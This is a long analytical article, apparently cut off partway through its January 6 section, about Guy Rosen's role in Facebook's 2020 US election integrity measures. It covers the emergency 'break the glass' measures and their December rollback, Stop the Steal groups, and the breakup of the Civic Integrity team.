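# Guy Rosen on protecting the 2020 US election and its aftermath

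## What Rosen said Facebook would do before Election Day

Guy Rosen was Facebook's vice president of integrity during the 2020 US presidential election, in which Joe Biden defeated President Donald Trump. Facebook uses "integrity" to mean finding and limiting harmful or deceptive content and accounts. The Civic Integrity team, under Samidh Chakrabarti, led the election preparations and developed a set of temporary emergency measures. The team reported to Rosen, according to *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, an unadopted draft by staff of the House committee that investigated the 2021 attack.

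Facebook wanted to avoid a repeat of 2016. During that year's campaign, the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a state-backed Russian organization, reached Americans through fake accounts and Pages, while other Russian actors stole and leaked Democratic Party emails. The deception became known only in the months after the vote. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that as many as 126 million Facebook users may have seen IRA material over two years.

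Much of integrity work depends on classifiers, which are machine-learning systems that estimate how likely a post or group is to belong to a category, such as hate speech. Depending on the estimate, Facebook can remove a post, send it to a human reviewer, or demote it, which means ranking it lower so that fewer people see it.

*Preparing for Election Day* (Rosen, 2020) set out Facebook's plan on October 7, less than four weeks before the vote. Rosen and three colleagues explained it to reporters on a press call the same day, and Facebook (2020) published the transcript. Rosen said Facebook had done more than any other company over the previous four years to secure elections, citing more than 35,000 people working on safety and security and a network of over 70 fact-checking organizations. These figures measure effort, and most of the call was about the results Facebook expected from it.

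Mike Isaac of the *New York Times* asked why Facebook was announcing more changes a few weeks after describing an earlier set as the last. Rosen answered that Facebook had continued its scenario planning and that the additions mainly concerned the period after the election.

### The operations center

Facebook's plan centered on its Elections Operations Center, which it first ran for the 2018 midterms and moved online when the pandemic began. Specialists in threat intelligence, data science, engineering, operations and law worked there in small groups called pods. One pod watched ordinary posts and another watched ads. Others handled misinformation, conducted deep investigations and monitored all 50 states.

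The pods received posts that users had reported or classifiers had flagged, as well as threats passed on by the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and state election officials.

The Crisis Assessment Dashboard tracked signals such as hate speech and voter interference in Pages and Groups, state by state and almost in real time. If hate speech in Michigan groups, say, jumped well above its usual level, the dashboard would alert an operations team. Reviewers would then read the posts behind the spike, look into where they came from and remove whatever broke Facebook's rules.

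The parallel review system dealt with posts that the usual process might catch too late. Classifiers are trained to detect known categories of content, so they can miss a new kind of rumor. The parallel system sent human reviewers posts that were going viral, or that Facebook predicted would, regardless of category.

Facebook checked posts flagged by either tool against its rules, so a false post that broke no rule could set off every alert and still stay up. Reviewers' capacity was also limited. Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* asked what share of user reports Facebook handled within 24 hours. Rosen gave no figure, and said reviewers prioritized reports by severity and reach and might not get to all of them.

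### Removals for voter interference

The rules against voter interference covered false statements about when, where and how to vote, including indirect ones. Monika Bickert, vice president for content policy, gave the example of a user posting that they had heard anyone with a driver's license would get a ballot. Between March and September 2020, Facebook removed more than 120,000 pieces of Facebook and Instagram content in the US under these rules. *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021) puts the total from March to Election Day at more than 265,000.

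So roughly 145,000 of the removals came in the last five weeks, more than in the seven months before. Some rise was likely as voting approached, but Facebook had also widened its rules. On October 7 it banned calls to watch the polls that used militarized language or suggested the goal was to intimidate voters or officials. Bickert confirmed that a Donald Trump Jr. video calling for an "army" would break the new rule if someone posted it again. The existing copy could stay, because Facebook generally did not apply new rules to old posts.

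Neither total shows how much Facebook missed. Bickert also said that in the 2018 midterms the company had removed over 90 percent of voter-suppression content before anyone reported it. That percentage is based only on the content Facebook found, so it also leaves out whatever the company missed.

### Labels, and what they did to sharing

Many false claims about the election did not break Facebook's rules on voter interference. Facebook planned to leave these posts up and add labels with information. Rosen's post and a policy summary that Facebook released with it covered four such cases. Most of the labels would link to the Voting Information Center, a section of Facebook's apps with election results and facts about voting.

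| Situation | What Facebook planned to do |
|---|---|
| Polls have closed and counting continues | Put a notice at the top of Facebook and Instagram, and label candidates' posts with a link to the Voting Information Center |
| A candidate or party claims victory too early | State in the notice and on presidential candidates' posts that counting continues and nobody has won yet; remove ads that make the claim |
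| A candidate or party contests the winner that major news outlets have declared | Name the declared winner in the notice and on presidential candidates' posts |
| A post questions the election's legitimacy, or claims that a lawful method such as mail voting leads to fraud | Attach a label with reliable information about the election and voting methods |

Elizabeth Culliford of Reuters suggested on the call that Facebook had been slow to attach specific labels. Rosen disagreed, saying Facebook's systems applied them in real time, and predicted that people would find it very hard to miss the authoritative information. He did not say that a label would stop a false post from spreading.

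Labels barely reduced the spread of Trump's false claims. In November 2020, BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Knows That Adding Labels To Trump's False Claims Does Little* reported an internal discussion in which a Facebook data scientist estimated that labels cut reshares by about 8 percent. The data scientist added that nobody had expected the labels to reduce the spread of false content, because they were meant to provide context. That month Trump twice posted "I won the Election!", and the two posts together drew about 90,000 shares. If the 8 percent estimate holds for those posts, they would have drawn about 98,000 without labels.

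Facebook had a stronger tool than labels in its fact-checking program. In 2017 it said that a "false" rating from a fact-checker reduced a post's spread by 80 percent, and according to the policy summary of October 2020, such a rating brought demotion as well as a label. But Facebook did not let its fact-checkers rate politicians' posts. BuzzFeed News reported that a civic integrity researcher told colleagues that under this policy, the alternative to the labels was nothing. The weak effect on Trump's posts therefore resulted from the decision to exempt politicians from fact-checking, and faster labeling would have made little difference.

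Media Matters' *Facebook keeps touting its labels* (2021) counted at least 506 labeled Trump posts and found that they drew on average more than twice the interactions of Trump's posts overall. The campaign group suggested that labels had amplified the falsehoods, but the comparison cannot show that. Facebook labeled posts about the election, the subject Trump's followers cared about most that autumn, and those posts would probably have drawn more attention anyway.

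Fact-checking of everyone else's posts led to warnings on more than 150 million pieces of content, according to Facebook's October summary, and by November 19 the total had passed 180 million, as Abril (2020) reported in *Facebook reveals that massive amounts of misinformation flooded its service*. The warnings varied. The Markup's *Trump's False Posts Were Treated with Kid Gloves by Facebook* (2021), which drew on a panel of users who shared their feeds, describes a false post that carried only a link to related articles when a media personality with about two million followers shared it. Four days later, when a user's friend shared the same post, it carried a plain notice that it was false.

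### The two-stage limit on political ads

Facebook held ads to stricter rules than posts. An advertiser could not claim victory early or call a lawful voting method inherently fraudulent, while Facebook would label an ordinary user's post that did the same. It is harder to judge how well Facebook enforced the ad rules. The committee staff draft counts more than 750 different Trump campaign ads on Facebook and Instagram between August 15 and Election Day. Some of them questioned the integrity of the voting process, though a few of these may predate the rule.

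In addition to the content rules, Facebook would set two limits on when ads could run. From October 27 to November 3, it would accept no new ads about elections, politics or social issues, but ads that had already run could continue. Rosen reasoned that journalists and fact-checkers could already examine the older ads in Facebook's public ad library, but would have no time to examine a new false claim made in the last days. After the polls closed on November 3, Facebook would stop all such ads, including the older ones. Sarah Schiff, who led the political advertising product, told reporters to expect this pause to last a week. Rosen later said it lasted until the inauguration in January.

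The evidence on ads before the vote is unusually good. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, first released in 2025, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before Election Day, they replaced political ads with other ads in the feeds of randomly chosen participants. This had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, belief in the election's legitimacy, participation, opinions of the candidates or turnout. For knowledge, polarization and perceived legitimacy, the results rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations. For comparison, college graduates in the study scored 0.67 standard deviations above other participants on knowledge.

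Removing all political ads for six weeks is a much bigger change than refusing new ones for one week, so it would be surprising if the smaller step had affected these outcomes when the larger one did not. One likely reason for the lack of effect is that campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters, often to ask for money. The finding is limited because the participants had volunteered and many of the outcomes were self-reported. The experiment also leaves the second stage untested, because it covered ads before the vote and the pause began afterward, when the dispute over the result was at its height.

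### Deceptive networks, foreign and domestic

The 2016 problem fell under what Facebook calls coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which accounts or Pages work together while misleading people about who runs them and why. Facebook's *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) adds that fake accounts must be central to the operation. Facebook judges a network by its behavior, regardless of what it posts. If the network is foreign or works for a government, Facebook removes everything connected to it, including the organizations behind it. For other domestic networks, it removes only the accounts, Pages and groups directly involved.

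Rosen said on the call that Facebook had disrupted more than 100 such networks worldwide since 2016. The August report starts the same count in 2017 and notes that the first and hundredth networks both had links to the IRA.

The hundredth was PeaceData, a supposedly independent news site in English and Arabic. Its operators invented editors, gave them AI-generated faces and recruited real freelance writers who did not know whom they were working for. They offered up to $250 an article, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). In *IRA Again*, a report for the research company Graphika, Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) concluded that the network was courting left-wing voters, partly to steer them away from Biden. It had little success. Facebook removed 13 accounts and two Pages in August 2020, after a tip from the FBI. About 14,000 accounts followed the Pages, but only about 200 followed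 the English one. The Arabic Page's following also looks doubtful, because one of its posts drew eight likes and then more than 9,600 when the Page repeated it the next day.

Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of security policy, said on the call that networks were getting smaller and reaching fewer people because Facebook was catching them earlier. PeaceData fitted this account, but the next day *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (Gleicher, 2020) announced a domestic takedown that fitted it much less well.

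Rally Forge, an American marketing firm, had run fake accounts since 2018 on behalf of Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization, and a pro-hunting group. The accounts posed as ordinary Americans and left comments under news stories. Some pretended to be left-leaning in 2018, but in 2020 they praised Trump and criticized Biden. Facebook's automated systems caught many of them, so the operators created accounts under slight variations of their own names. Facebook investigated only after the *Washington Post* reported on the operation in September. It eventually banned the firm and removed 202 Facebook accounts, 54 Pages and 76 Instagram accounts, which had spent about $1.15 million on ads. The Hill's *Facebook removes accounts tied to pro-Trump student group* reported that Turning Point USA's own page, with more than two million followers, stayed up.

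Stanford's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown* first judged the audience modest, finding that most of the Pages had small followings and that the fake comments drew little response. Appel and colleagues later used Meta's own data on what users saw and measured a far larger reach. Rally Forge's network, which was American and had been running for two years, had the widest reach in their study. About 15,500 US Facebook users saw posts from PeaceData, while 13.4 million saw posts from Rally Forge's network. Only 1.3 million of them saw the posts directly from the network's accounts; the rest saw them because people outside the network reshared them. Rally Forge did not necessarily deceive all 13.4 million, since Stanford found that the vast majority of the removed content was fairly standard advocacy.

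Rosen later counted 16 networks that had targeted the US in the 2020 election: five Russian, five Iranian, one Chinese and five domestic. His count leaves out networks that used politics to make money. Appel and colleagues examined 36 of these alongside 13 cases of coordinated inauthentic behavior, and found that the money-making networks reached 27.7 million Facebook users while the others reached 15.3 million. Exposure to both kinds of network was low. Among study participants who saw any of this material in the weeks before the election, it made up an average of 0.3 percent of the political content they viewed. This evidence mostly supports what Rosen said about foreign interference.

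Facebook's defenses were weaker against domestic deception, as its employees had foreseen. The committee staff draft describes an internal exercise from early 2020 in which Facebook employees ranked threats to the election. They rated the risk that domestic actors would use inauthentic behavior to suppress votes or spread misinformation as "very high", because the company "was doing nothing to address it". By October Facebook had taken some action, removing Rally Forge's network and, over the summer, one with links to Trump's associate Roger Stone. But the employees were concerned about a wider group, including political parties, political action committees and activists, who can do much of their joint work without fake accounts. The employees needed leadership's approval to take on the problem, and forecast that even with it the risk would fall only from "very high" to "high".

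## The temporary emergency measures and when they were switched off

The committee staff draft is also the main source for what Facebook did about this wider domestic threat. Investigators called the Purple Team wrote it after more than a year of work on company documents and interviews with current and former employees. The Washington Post reported in *What the Jan. 6 probe found out about social media* (2023) that the committee cut the 122-page memo to a handful of pages and did not include it in the final report as a separate chapter or appendix. People familiar with the decision told the newspaper that committee leaders were reluctant to examine Republican extremism beyond Trump or to fight powerful technology companies. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes Silicon Valley, denied opposing its inclusion and said she had edited the text so that it cited the committee's evidence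 instead of news articles and opinion pieces.

According to Hendrix's *Read the January 6 Committee Social Media Report* (2023), the unadopted draft became public on January 17, 2023, when the Post updated its story with a link.

The draft is openly critical of Facebook and concludes that the company "did not even try" to deal with false claims about the election's legitimacy after the vote. Several of its staff wrote in Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation* that they had thought platforms might have held back to protect profits, but found little direct evidence of this for the 2020 election. Resistance inside the companies was more often political. The draft is unfinished, with missing words and some wrong dates, but its account of the emergency measures is stronger than most of the rest because it relies largely on a list of measures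 and dates that Facebook gave the committee.

### What employees told Rosen about groups

In August 2020 Rosen, Chakrabarti and Tom Alison, then a vice president of engineering, received an internal update about civic groups, which Facebook's systems classed as largely about politics or social issues. It warned that "harmful civic groups grow faster than our integrity systems can handle". One internal test counted a group as civic if more than 10 percent of the posts created or viewed in it over the past week were civic. That test needs at least a week of posts, and the draft describes systems that struggled to classify groups less than two or three weeks old. In at least some tests, the classifiers missed as much as 35 percent of civic material.

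Groups grew fastest in exactly those early days, with invitations as a major driver. Some went from no views to millions within weeks.

Rosen replied that the growth of these groups was a serious challenge. He agreed that the integrity staff would need a contact on the policy team, which reviewed product changes for political and public-relations risk. Facebook then set up a task force and built a tool, HERO-CO, that flagged risky groups for human review. By December, Facebook had used this process to remove 400 civic groups whose posts had drawn more than a billion views.

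Rosen also wrote to a colleague on the policy side to argue for slowing the groups down. He pointed out that "some of the largest civic groups are literally a couple of weeks old", and asked the colleague to imagine such groups growing in October or November before Facebook could respond. Andy O'Connell, then head of product policy and strategy, was skeptical. He noted that much of the content broke no written rule, and that Facebook had already turned down a limit on invitations in an earlier case, when 500 users sent 70,000 invitations to groups with vaccine misinformation. Chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg had been a "hard 'no'" on that limit. Rosen answered that Sandberg had rejected a limit on individual users, which was different from a limit on the groups.

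On September 2, a data scientist emailed Rosen a blunter warning that Facebook's systems could not catch "even a small fraction" of the hate, violence or misinformation on the platform, and that the company had overpromised. They asked Rosen to pause all group recommendations until after the election and to sharply limit the growth of new groups. They also raised the problem of "super-inviters", users who sent hundreds of group invitations a day. Another employee replied that pausing recommendations would do nothing about groups that were already large. The draft quotes Rosen's replies to the August update but no reply from him to this email.

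Facebook adopted part of what the data scientist wanted. It stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old, and on October 20 it stopped recommending any civic groups in the US. It had good reason to, because 14.6 percent of the times it showed users a recommendation for a civic group, the group was one it later took down for breaking its rules, compared with 0.8 percent for other groups.

In August, Rosen understood the problem and argued for limits on growth despite colleagues' doubts. The emails do not show how hard he pushed for those limits or whether he supported the September proposals.

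### Demotion in proportion to confidence

Facebook had 63 emergency measures, which it called "break the glass" measures. In the same email thread as the September warning, one employee called a type of demotion "the most meaningful lever we've found to reduce hate speech prevalence". Facebook demoted each post in proportion to a classifier's estimate of how likely it was to be hate speech, so a post rated 10 percent likely dropped by 10 percent and one rated 80 percent likely dropped by 80 percent.

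A classifier's precision is the share of the posts it flags that break the rule. Its recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that it flags. Raising one usually lowers the other, because a classifier set to catch more rule-breaking posts also flags more posts that don't break the rule.

The employee said Facebook took automatic action against hate speech only at 95 percent precision, which gave a recall of about 1 percent. If users published 10,000 hateful posts, Facebook would catch about 100 of them, along with about 5 innocent posts, and miss 9,900. To reach even 10 percent recall, it would have to let precision fall below 25 percent. It would then catch 1,000 hateful posts and wrongly flag at least 3,000 innocent ones.

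Few people would accept removing 3,000 innocent posts to get rid of 1,000 hateful ones. Demotion is easier to accept because the innocent posts stay up and the penalty is small when the classifier is unsure. The employee estimated that demotion could reach up to 20 times as much hate speech as removal and similar actions did. But if the classifier's estimates are accurate, nine out of ten posts with a score of 10 percent break no rule, and Facebook would still demote them slightly. Facebook told the committee's staff that its emergency measures carried a high risk of such errors, which it accepted only for the election period.

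Low recall also weakened the rules for removing groups. Facebook had changed these rules so that a group could be removed after three recorded violations, or "strikes", instead of five. But if Facebook detected only 1 percent of violations, a group with three strikes might have committed about 300.

In April 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had met a task force that was considering demotion and other steps short of removal. He initially limited the strength of the demotion because he worried about its effect on "meaningful social interactions", the company's main measure of how much users engaged with each other's posts. He later allowed it at full strength, but only as an emergency measure. When it came up again in the September thread, John Hegeman, the head of News Feed, wrote that he would support wider use but that this would mean "relitigating a prior decision".

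This episode fits poorly with the investigators' conclusion that resistance was mainly political. Zuckerberg was concerned about engagement, which is closely tied to advertising revenue, even if nobody in the discussion mentioned money.

### Limits on invitations, comments, links and news

In mid-October Facebook capped the number of group invitations one user could send at 100. The previous limit may have been as high as 2,250. The draft describes the cap both as a daily limit and as a limit for each group, and its staff noted that they had received inconsistent information. In the vaccine case, where the 500 users sent an average of 140 invitations each, a total cap of 100 would have held them to 50,000 invitations, while a daily cap would not have affected anyone who spread the invitations over two days.

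Facebook also froze comments on posts in groups where many comments contained hate speech or incitement to violence. Its classifiers worked less well on comments, and most of the worrying groups had very low rates of user reports, according to Ryan Beiermeister, who oversaw the work on abusive groups. Her team believed that few members objected to what they read because they tended to think alike.

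The "virality circuit breaker" slowed the spread of links to new or unknown websites that might carry misinformation. Facebook has no track record for a new site, so the measure slowed its links without waiting for Facebook to judge the content. Hegeman wanted to make it permanent, but Facebook did not.

The news measure used News Ecosystem Quality, Facebook's score for how trustworthy a publisher was. Facebook moved publishers with low scores down in users' feeds and those with high scores up. Zuckerberg delayed the change in October because he did not want to change which news sources people saw just before the vote. Facebook introduced it on November 7, after reports of violence and incitement on the platform had jumped, by as much as 45 percent by some counts. Up to 70 percent of the posts from Pages that attacked the election's legitimacy came from publishers with low scores.

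The table shows when Facebook started, weakened and ended eight of the measures, according to the draft. The percentages come from Facebook's list, which does not make clear whether they refer to the strength of a measure or the share of users it covered.

| Measure | Launched | Weakened | Ended | Relaunched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion in proportion to confidence | October 20–26; at 100% by October 29 | December 2, to 50% | December 3 | In response to January 6 |
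| Comment freeze in high-risk groups | Late October | No step listed | December 1 | In response to January 6 |
| Brake on links from unknown sites | October 9 | December 1–8, to 75%, 50%, then 25% | December 10 | None listed |
| Demotion by news-quality score | November 7 | December 1–8, to 75%, 50%, then 25% | December 10 | January 13 |
| Demotion of users who repeatedly shared misinformation | November 5 | December 2, to 50% | December 3 | January 14 |
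| Cap on group invitations | Mid-October | No step listed | December 16 | After January 6; no date given |
| Demotion by half of posts at least 50% likely to be hate speech | November 5 | December 9, when the threshold rose to 70% | Never | January 6, when the threshold returned to 50% |
| No recommendations of civic groups | October 20 | No step listed | Never | Not applicable |

Several dates in the draft conflict. The list has the comment freeze starting on "1/21" and an increase on October 23, so the first date is almost certainly a slip for October 21. Elsewhere, the draft says the freeze started in late October. The pause on recommending new groups begins in late September in one passage and on October 4 in another. Facebook ended the relaunched proportional demotion on either January 25 or January 29.

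It is harder to establish when Facebook began demoting repeat sharers of misinformation. The list gives November 5, but an internal Facebook chart attributes a fall in misinformation in late September to a "Repeat Offender" demotion. The company may have run an earlier version, perhaps only in groups. None of these conflicts changes the broad pattern, which is that Facebook introduced most of the measures in October and early November and withdrew many of them in the first half of December.

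### The December rollback

By the beginning of December, Facebook's metrics for violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels. The company set December 8 as its target date for the rollback. According to the draft, it withdrew at least 34 of the 63 measures "after that date", but this cannot be true of all of them, because the list shows several ending between November 30 and December 7. December 8 is better understood as the middle of a rollback that took about two and a half weeks.

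Staff debated the measures one by one, and Facebook extended several that filtered, demoted or deleted possible incitement because it was still concerned about violent comments. A Facebook official later told ABC News for its article *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response* that the company had disabled measures gradually and used specific metrics to decide when. Rosen also called the process gradual in his public account of October 2021. Facebook did wind down the brake on links and the news-quality demotion in steps over ten days, but it took proportional demotion from full strength to nothing in two days, which fits that description much less well.

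On December 8 an employee noted that Facebook had switched off three other measures "prematurely due to execution error": the comment freeze, a trigger that disabled comments on group threads with a lot of violent incitement, and a block on groups changing their names to terms that attacked the election's legitimacy. Facebook decided not to restore them. The recorded reasons were that they were "not likely to be obvious" and that reactivating them was not "worth the risk". It is unclear what risk the employees meant.

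All three measures applied to groups, where the classifiers were weak and users seldom reported violations. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, citing a company spreadsheet, reported that technical glitches kept Facebook from fully reinstating the block on name changes during the Capitol attack. Without the block, a group could gain members under one name and then become a Stop the Steal group.

The cap on invitations lasted until December 16. Facebook withdrew it because of its effect on the growth of groups, not because incitement had fallen. Rosen had written to his policy colleague in August about this kind of conflict, which he called "the usual growth vs. integrity tension".

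### The request to keep protections for Georgia

Two runoff elections in Georgia on January 5, 2021 would decide which party controlled the US Senate. On November 17, Zuckerberg and Twitter's chief executive promised a Senate committee that they would act vigorously to protect the runoffs, AP (2020) reported. A week later, five senators wrote to Zuckerberg to ask whether Facebook was using "all of the same content moderation measures" as in the presidential election and, if not, which ones it had dropped. They mentioned limits on the algorithmic amplification of misinformation in the letter, which the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2020) published.

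On December 3, the day proportional demotion ended, Facebook's leadership discussed a request from Senator Richard Blumenthal. According to the draft, they held that emergency measures were for national events that threatened to overwhelm the company's usual processes, and that a state election did not qualify. It is unclear from the draft whether Rosen took part.

Facebook kept much of its ordinary election work. In *An Update on the Georgia Runoff Elections*, Schiff (2020) announced on December 15 that Facebook would run the Elections Operations Center, label posts that attacked the legitimacy of voting, and enforce its rules on voter interference. It would also let authorized advertisers run ads about the Georgia runoffs, as an exception to the national pause. The post did not mention the emergency measures that Facebook had withdrawn over the previous two weeks.

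The company's reasoning was consistent with its design of the measures for sudden surges in activity. But it treated Georgia as a separate local contest while the president was still disputing the national result. The senators had connected the two in their letter, where they described false claims about the general election as part of the threat to the runoffs.

### Why press reports counted 22

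The public did not learn the extent of the rollback for months. On January 11, 2021, Rosen and Bickert (2021) correctly wrote in *Our Preparations Ahead of Inauguration Day* that Facebook had kept some emergency measures in place since before the election, such as no longer recommending civic groups. They then listed "several additional ones" from the previous week, including automatic limits on comments in groups and stronger demotion of posts that probably broke the rules. They did not mention that Facebook had used versions of both in the autumn and withdrawn them in early December.

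Details emerged in October 2021 from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had given to regulators and Congress. *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection*, an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that Facebook had rolled back "as many as 22" measures after the election, and cited an internal spreadsheet. That is well below the 34 in the committee staff draft.

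The two numbers probably come from different lists. *Not stopping 'Stop the Steal'* (O'Sullivan, Subramaniam and Duffy) describes a chart titled "Capitol Protest BTG Response", which Haugen photographed less than two hours after rioters breached the Capitol. The chart listed measures that Facebook could use that day, including a set labelled "US2020 Levers, previously rolled back". Fortune (2021) reported from the same document that managers approved several measures at emergency meetings later in the day. If this chart was the spreadsheet behind the press count, the 22 were measures that Facebook was considering reusing in response to the attack. The committee's staff had the full list of measures Facebook had deployed, so 34 is the better figure for the size of the rollback.

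Even the higher number only roughly measures how much protection Facebook withdrew, because it counts proportional demotion, which applied to posts across the platform, the same as the block on changing a group's name. It is also unclear how the staff counted measures that Facebook weakened but kept, such as the hate-speech demotion whose threshold rose from 50 to 70 percent on December 9.

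## Stop the Steal, the reorganised team and January 6

The first Stop the Steal group appeared on Facebook on election night, while states were still counting votes. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* names Kylie Jane Kremer, a pro-Trump activist, as its founder. The committee staff draft dates the group to November 4 and also credits her mother, Amy Kremer, and the far-right activist Ali Alexander. By Facebook's figures, the group lasted 22 hours and 23 minutes and gained 361,292 members, about 16,000 an hour. Members wrote 7,334 posts and 206,196 comments.

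Facebook removed the group on November 5 because it contained calls for violence. The company had no rule against false claims that delegitimized the election, so it made what it calls a "spirit of the policy" decision, an ad hoc removal that no written rule clearly required. It also restricted results for "Stop the Steal" in its main search, a step it rarely took. But it didn't restrict the term in its separate search for groups until January 8, so people could still look for replacement groups there for two months.

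At their peak, Stop the Steal groups made up almost all of the fastest-growing groups on Facebook. The company reviewed 321 Stop the Steal groups in November and acted against 43, or 13 percent. A company chart appears to attribute 29 of those actions to escalations and the HERO-CO review process, nine to automated systems and five to inauthentic behavior. The share of members affected may have been higher than 13 percent, since BuzzFeed News reported that Facebook removed the most populous groups. However, BuzzFeed News still found 66 active groups on January 8, the largest with 14,000 members.

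### Why most of the groups stayed up

The fullest explanation is "Stop the Steal and Patriot Party", a study that an internal Facebook task force posted on the company's message board in March 2021. BuzzFeed News revealed it in April and then published the text. Facebook said that the study was not definitive and that the task force had shared it widely by mistake.

The study called Facebook's enforcement "piecemeal". Staff judged each group, Page and post separately, and most of the individual posts and comments broke no rule. Staff could not remove a group until it had collected enough strikes for something else, such as hate speech. Meanwhile, according to the committee staff draft, employees regularly counted views on the most widely seen false claims about the election. The posts in one update had drawn tens of millions of views. They recorded the numbers for "situational awareness"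 because they had no rule to enforce.

The groups as a whole looked much worse than their individual posts. Nearly 43 percent of Stop the Steal groups contained at least five pieces of content that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89 percent of all civic groups. Some of that gap probably reflects size, since a large, busy group reaches five more easily than a small one, but size seems very unlikely to explain all of a nearly fiftyfold difference.

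Facebook did act against the false claims themselves. From November 5 to November 30, it demoted posts containing keywords associated with voter fraud or attacks on the election's legitimacy. The draft itself lists this measure, so its conclusion that Facebook "did not even try" is too strong. It is fairer to say that Facebook tried for less than four weeks and stopped while Trump was still contesting the result.

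The groups also grew faster than Facebook could assess them, as Rosen had feared in August. The company's automated systems struggled with new groups, and the first Stop the Steal group had become enormous in less than a day.

Invitations drove much of this growth. In the study, 67 percent of new members joined through an invitation, and 0.3 percent of inviters sent 30 percent of all invitations. The draft describes these super-inviters as 0.3 percent of members, which would be more people, since many members invited nobody. The top group of 137 super-inviters had each invited more than 500 people. Of these, 88 also ran other Stop the Steal groups, and 125 had probably disguised where they lived. But many people outside this small core also wanted to join the movement. A third of new members joined without an invitation, and 82 percent of inviters invited fewer than ten people.

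Facebook's cap on invitations was in force throughout November. It stopped 400 people from sending more invitations to the first group on November 4, and 250 on November 5. The study describes the cap as daily, so users could resume the next day, and some organizers used several accounts. Facebook also set a limit of 30 an hour for certain users who were adding recent friends to new groups. The groups still grew substantially, according to the study.

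The rules on coordinated inauthentic behavior also did little to help, because most administrators of these groups were real people. The study called the problem "coordinated authentic harm" and acknowledged that Facebook had little policy on it. It also said that it had been very difficult at the time to distinguish a coordinated campaign from frightened and confused people expressing themselves.

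### Fishman's objection to a ban

Brian Fishman, who directed Facebook's policy on counterterrorism and dangerous organizations, doubted that a rule against election denial would have solved the problem. In the January 6th Committee's *Interview of Brian Fishman* (2022), he described Stop the Steal as expressing a "genuine, misinformed view". He argued that Facebook could not have banned such claims without silencing a huge part of the political right, including politicians, publishers and commentators.

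YouTube banned claims of election fraud on December 9, but did not apply the ban to older videos. A large platform could therefore adopt such a rule, but it is unclear whether Facebook could have enforced one without the effect Fishman described, particularly when the president was the most prominent person making the claims.

Fishman nevertheless wanted Facebook to remove Stop the Steal groups more aggressively. Their membership overlapped considerably with that of militia Pages the company had already taken down. Facebook also had a policy against "violence-inducing conspiracy networks", which it had developed to remove QAnon, a conspiracy movement whose followers had committed murder and other violence. It declined to designate Stop the Steal under the same policy. This seems a more serious failure than the lack of a general ban, because designation would have targeted groups with links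 to violent organizations and left ordinary users free to say they thought the election was stolen.

### The end of the Civic Integrity team

On December 2, the day Facebook halved its proportional demotion, Rosen told staff that the company would split up the Civic Integrity team. The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* reported that the team's roughly 300 employees would join other teams in Central Integrity, a larger organization under Rosen. Chakrabarti was on leave and expected to look for a new role afterward.

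Rosen's plan divided the work into three parts: developing long-term responses to inauthentic behavior and other harms, building tools and infrastructure, and actively monitoring and mitigating problems. Facebook told the committee's staff that it wanted to make its integrity work more effective and apply the team's lessons in the rest of the company. It also told VICE News that it had not disbanded the team.

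Former employees told reporters that Facebook dissolved the team because management had grown tired of its criticism, according to an account carried by Nieman Lab. Haugen, a product manager on the team, believed the change weakened integrity work at a critical moment. She later told Tech Policy Press that she first contacted the reporter Jeff Horwitz on the day Facebook dissolved the team.

Facebook had been planning the reorganization for months, and Chakrabarti had commented on proposals in the summer and autumn, so it was not a reaction to Stop the Steal. But internal correspondence supports the former employees' point about friction. Rosen wrote to Hegeman that one of the problems on his mind was the "rocky relationship" between Hegeman's News Feed team and Civic Integrity. In a performance review, Rosen told Chakrabarti that meeting expectations would require "zero drama" in work with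 other teams. Chakrabarti took this as a thinly veiled attempt to discourage dissent.

A team whose job is largely to tell other teams to slow down their products will have some strained relationships. Facebook may have had good reasons to spread the team's expertise around, but it chose to do so while a movement against the election result was growing on its platform. The staff already reported to Rosen and mostly stayed in the same organization, so the company did not lose all their knowledge. But several people left around the time of the announcement, and Facebook no longer had a single team responsible for elections.

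### Chakrabarti's account of a refused proposal

Chakrabarti returned from leave in late January 2021 and sent Facebook's human resources department feedback on Rosen's leadership, accusing him of "prioritizing PR Risk over social harm". Chakrabarti also described a proposal he had made for a working group to study the "torrent of election delegitimizing content" on Facebook, which he thought could be as serious for the company as Russian interference in 2016.

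According to Chakrabarti, Rosen refused, saying that even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action". The draft cites no message in which Rosen wrote those words, and Chakrabarti set them down after the attack on the Capitol, after losing the team and after a critical review from Rosen. The account may still be true, but these are reasons to be careful with it. The draft's list of key findings goes too far by attributing the phrase to "Facebook leadership" as an established fact.

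Fishman's testimony offers some support, since Fishman recalled no follow-up before January 6 to Chakrabarti's request to study the subject. But the leaked study describes "many" projects on delegitimization that began after election night, including new classifiers and an investigation of the first groups. Both could be true if Rosen turned down a formal working group while individual teams carried on with more limited projects. A formal group would have been better placed to propose a new rule, and according to Chakrabarti, Rosen wanted to avoid such a proposal.

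### January 6 and Trump's accounts

On December 7, Facebook's security staff judged that the protests were "losing momentum". Fishman saw signals that were "really concerning" only after January 1, when the rhetoric changed across the web. On January 5, he asked for a crisis center to operate the next day, with staff ready to remove violent livestreams and respond to incitement.

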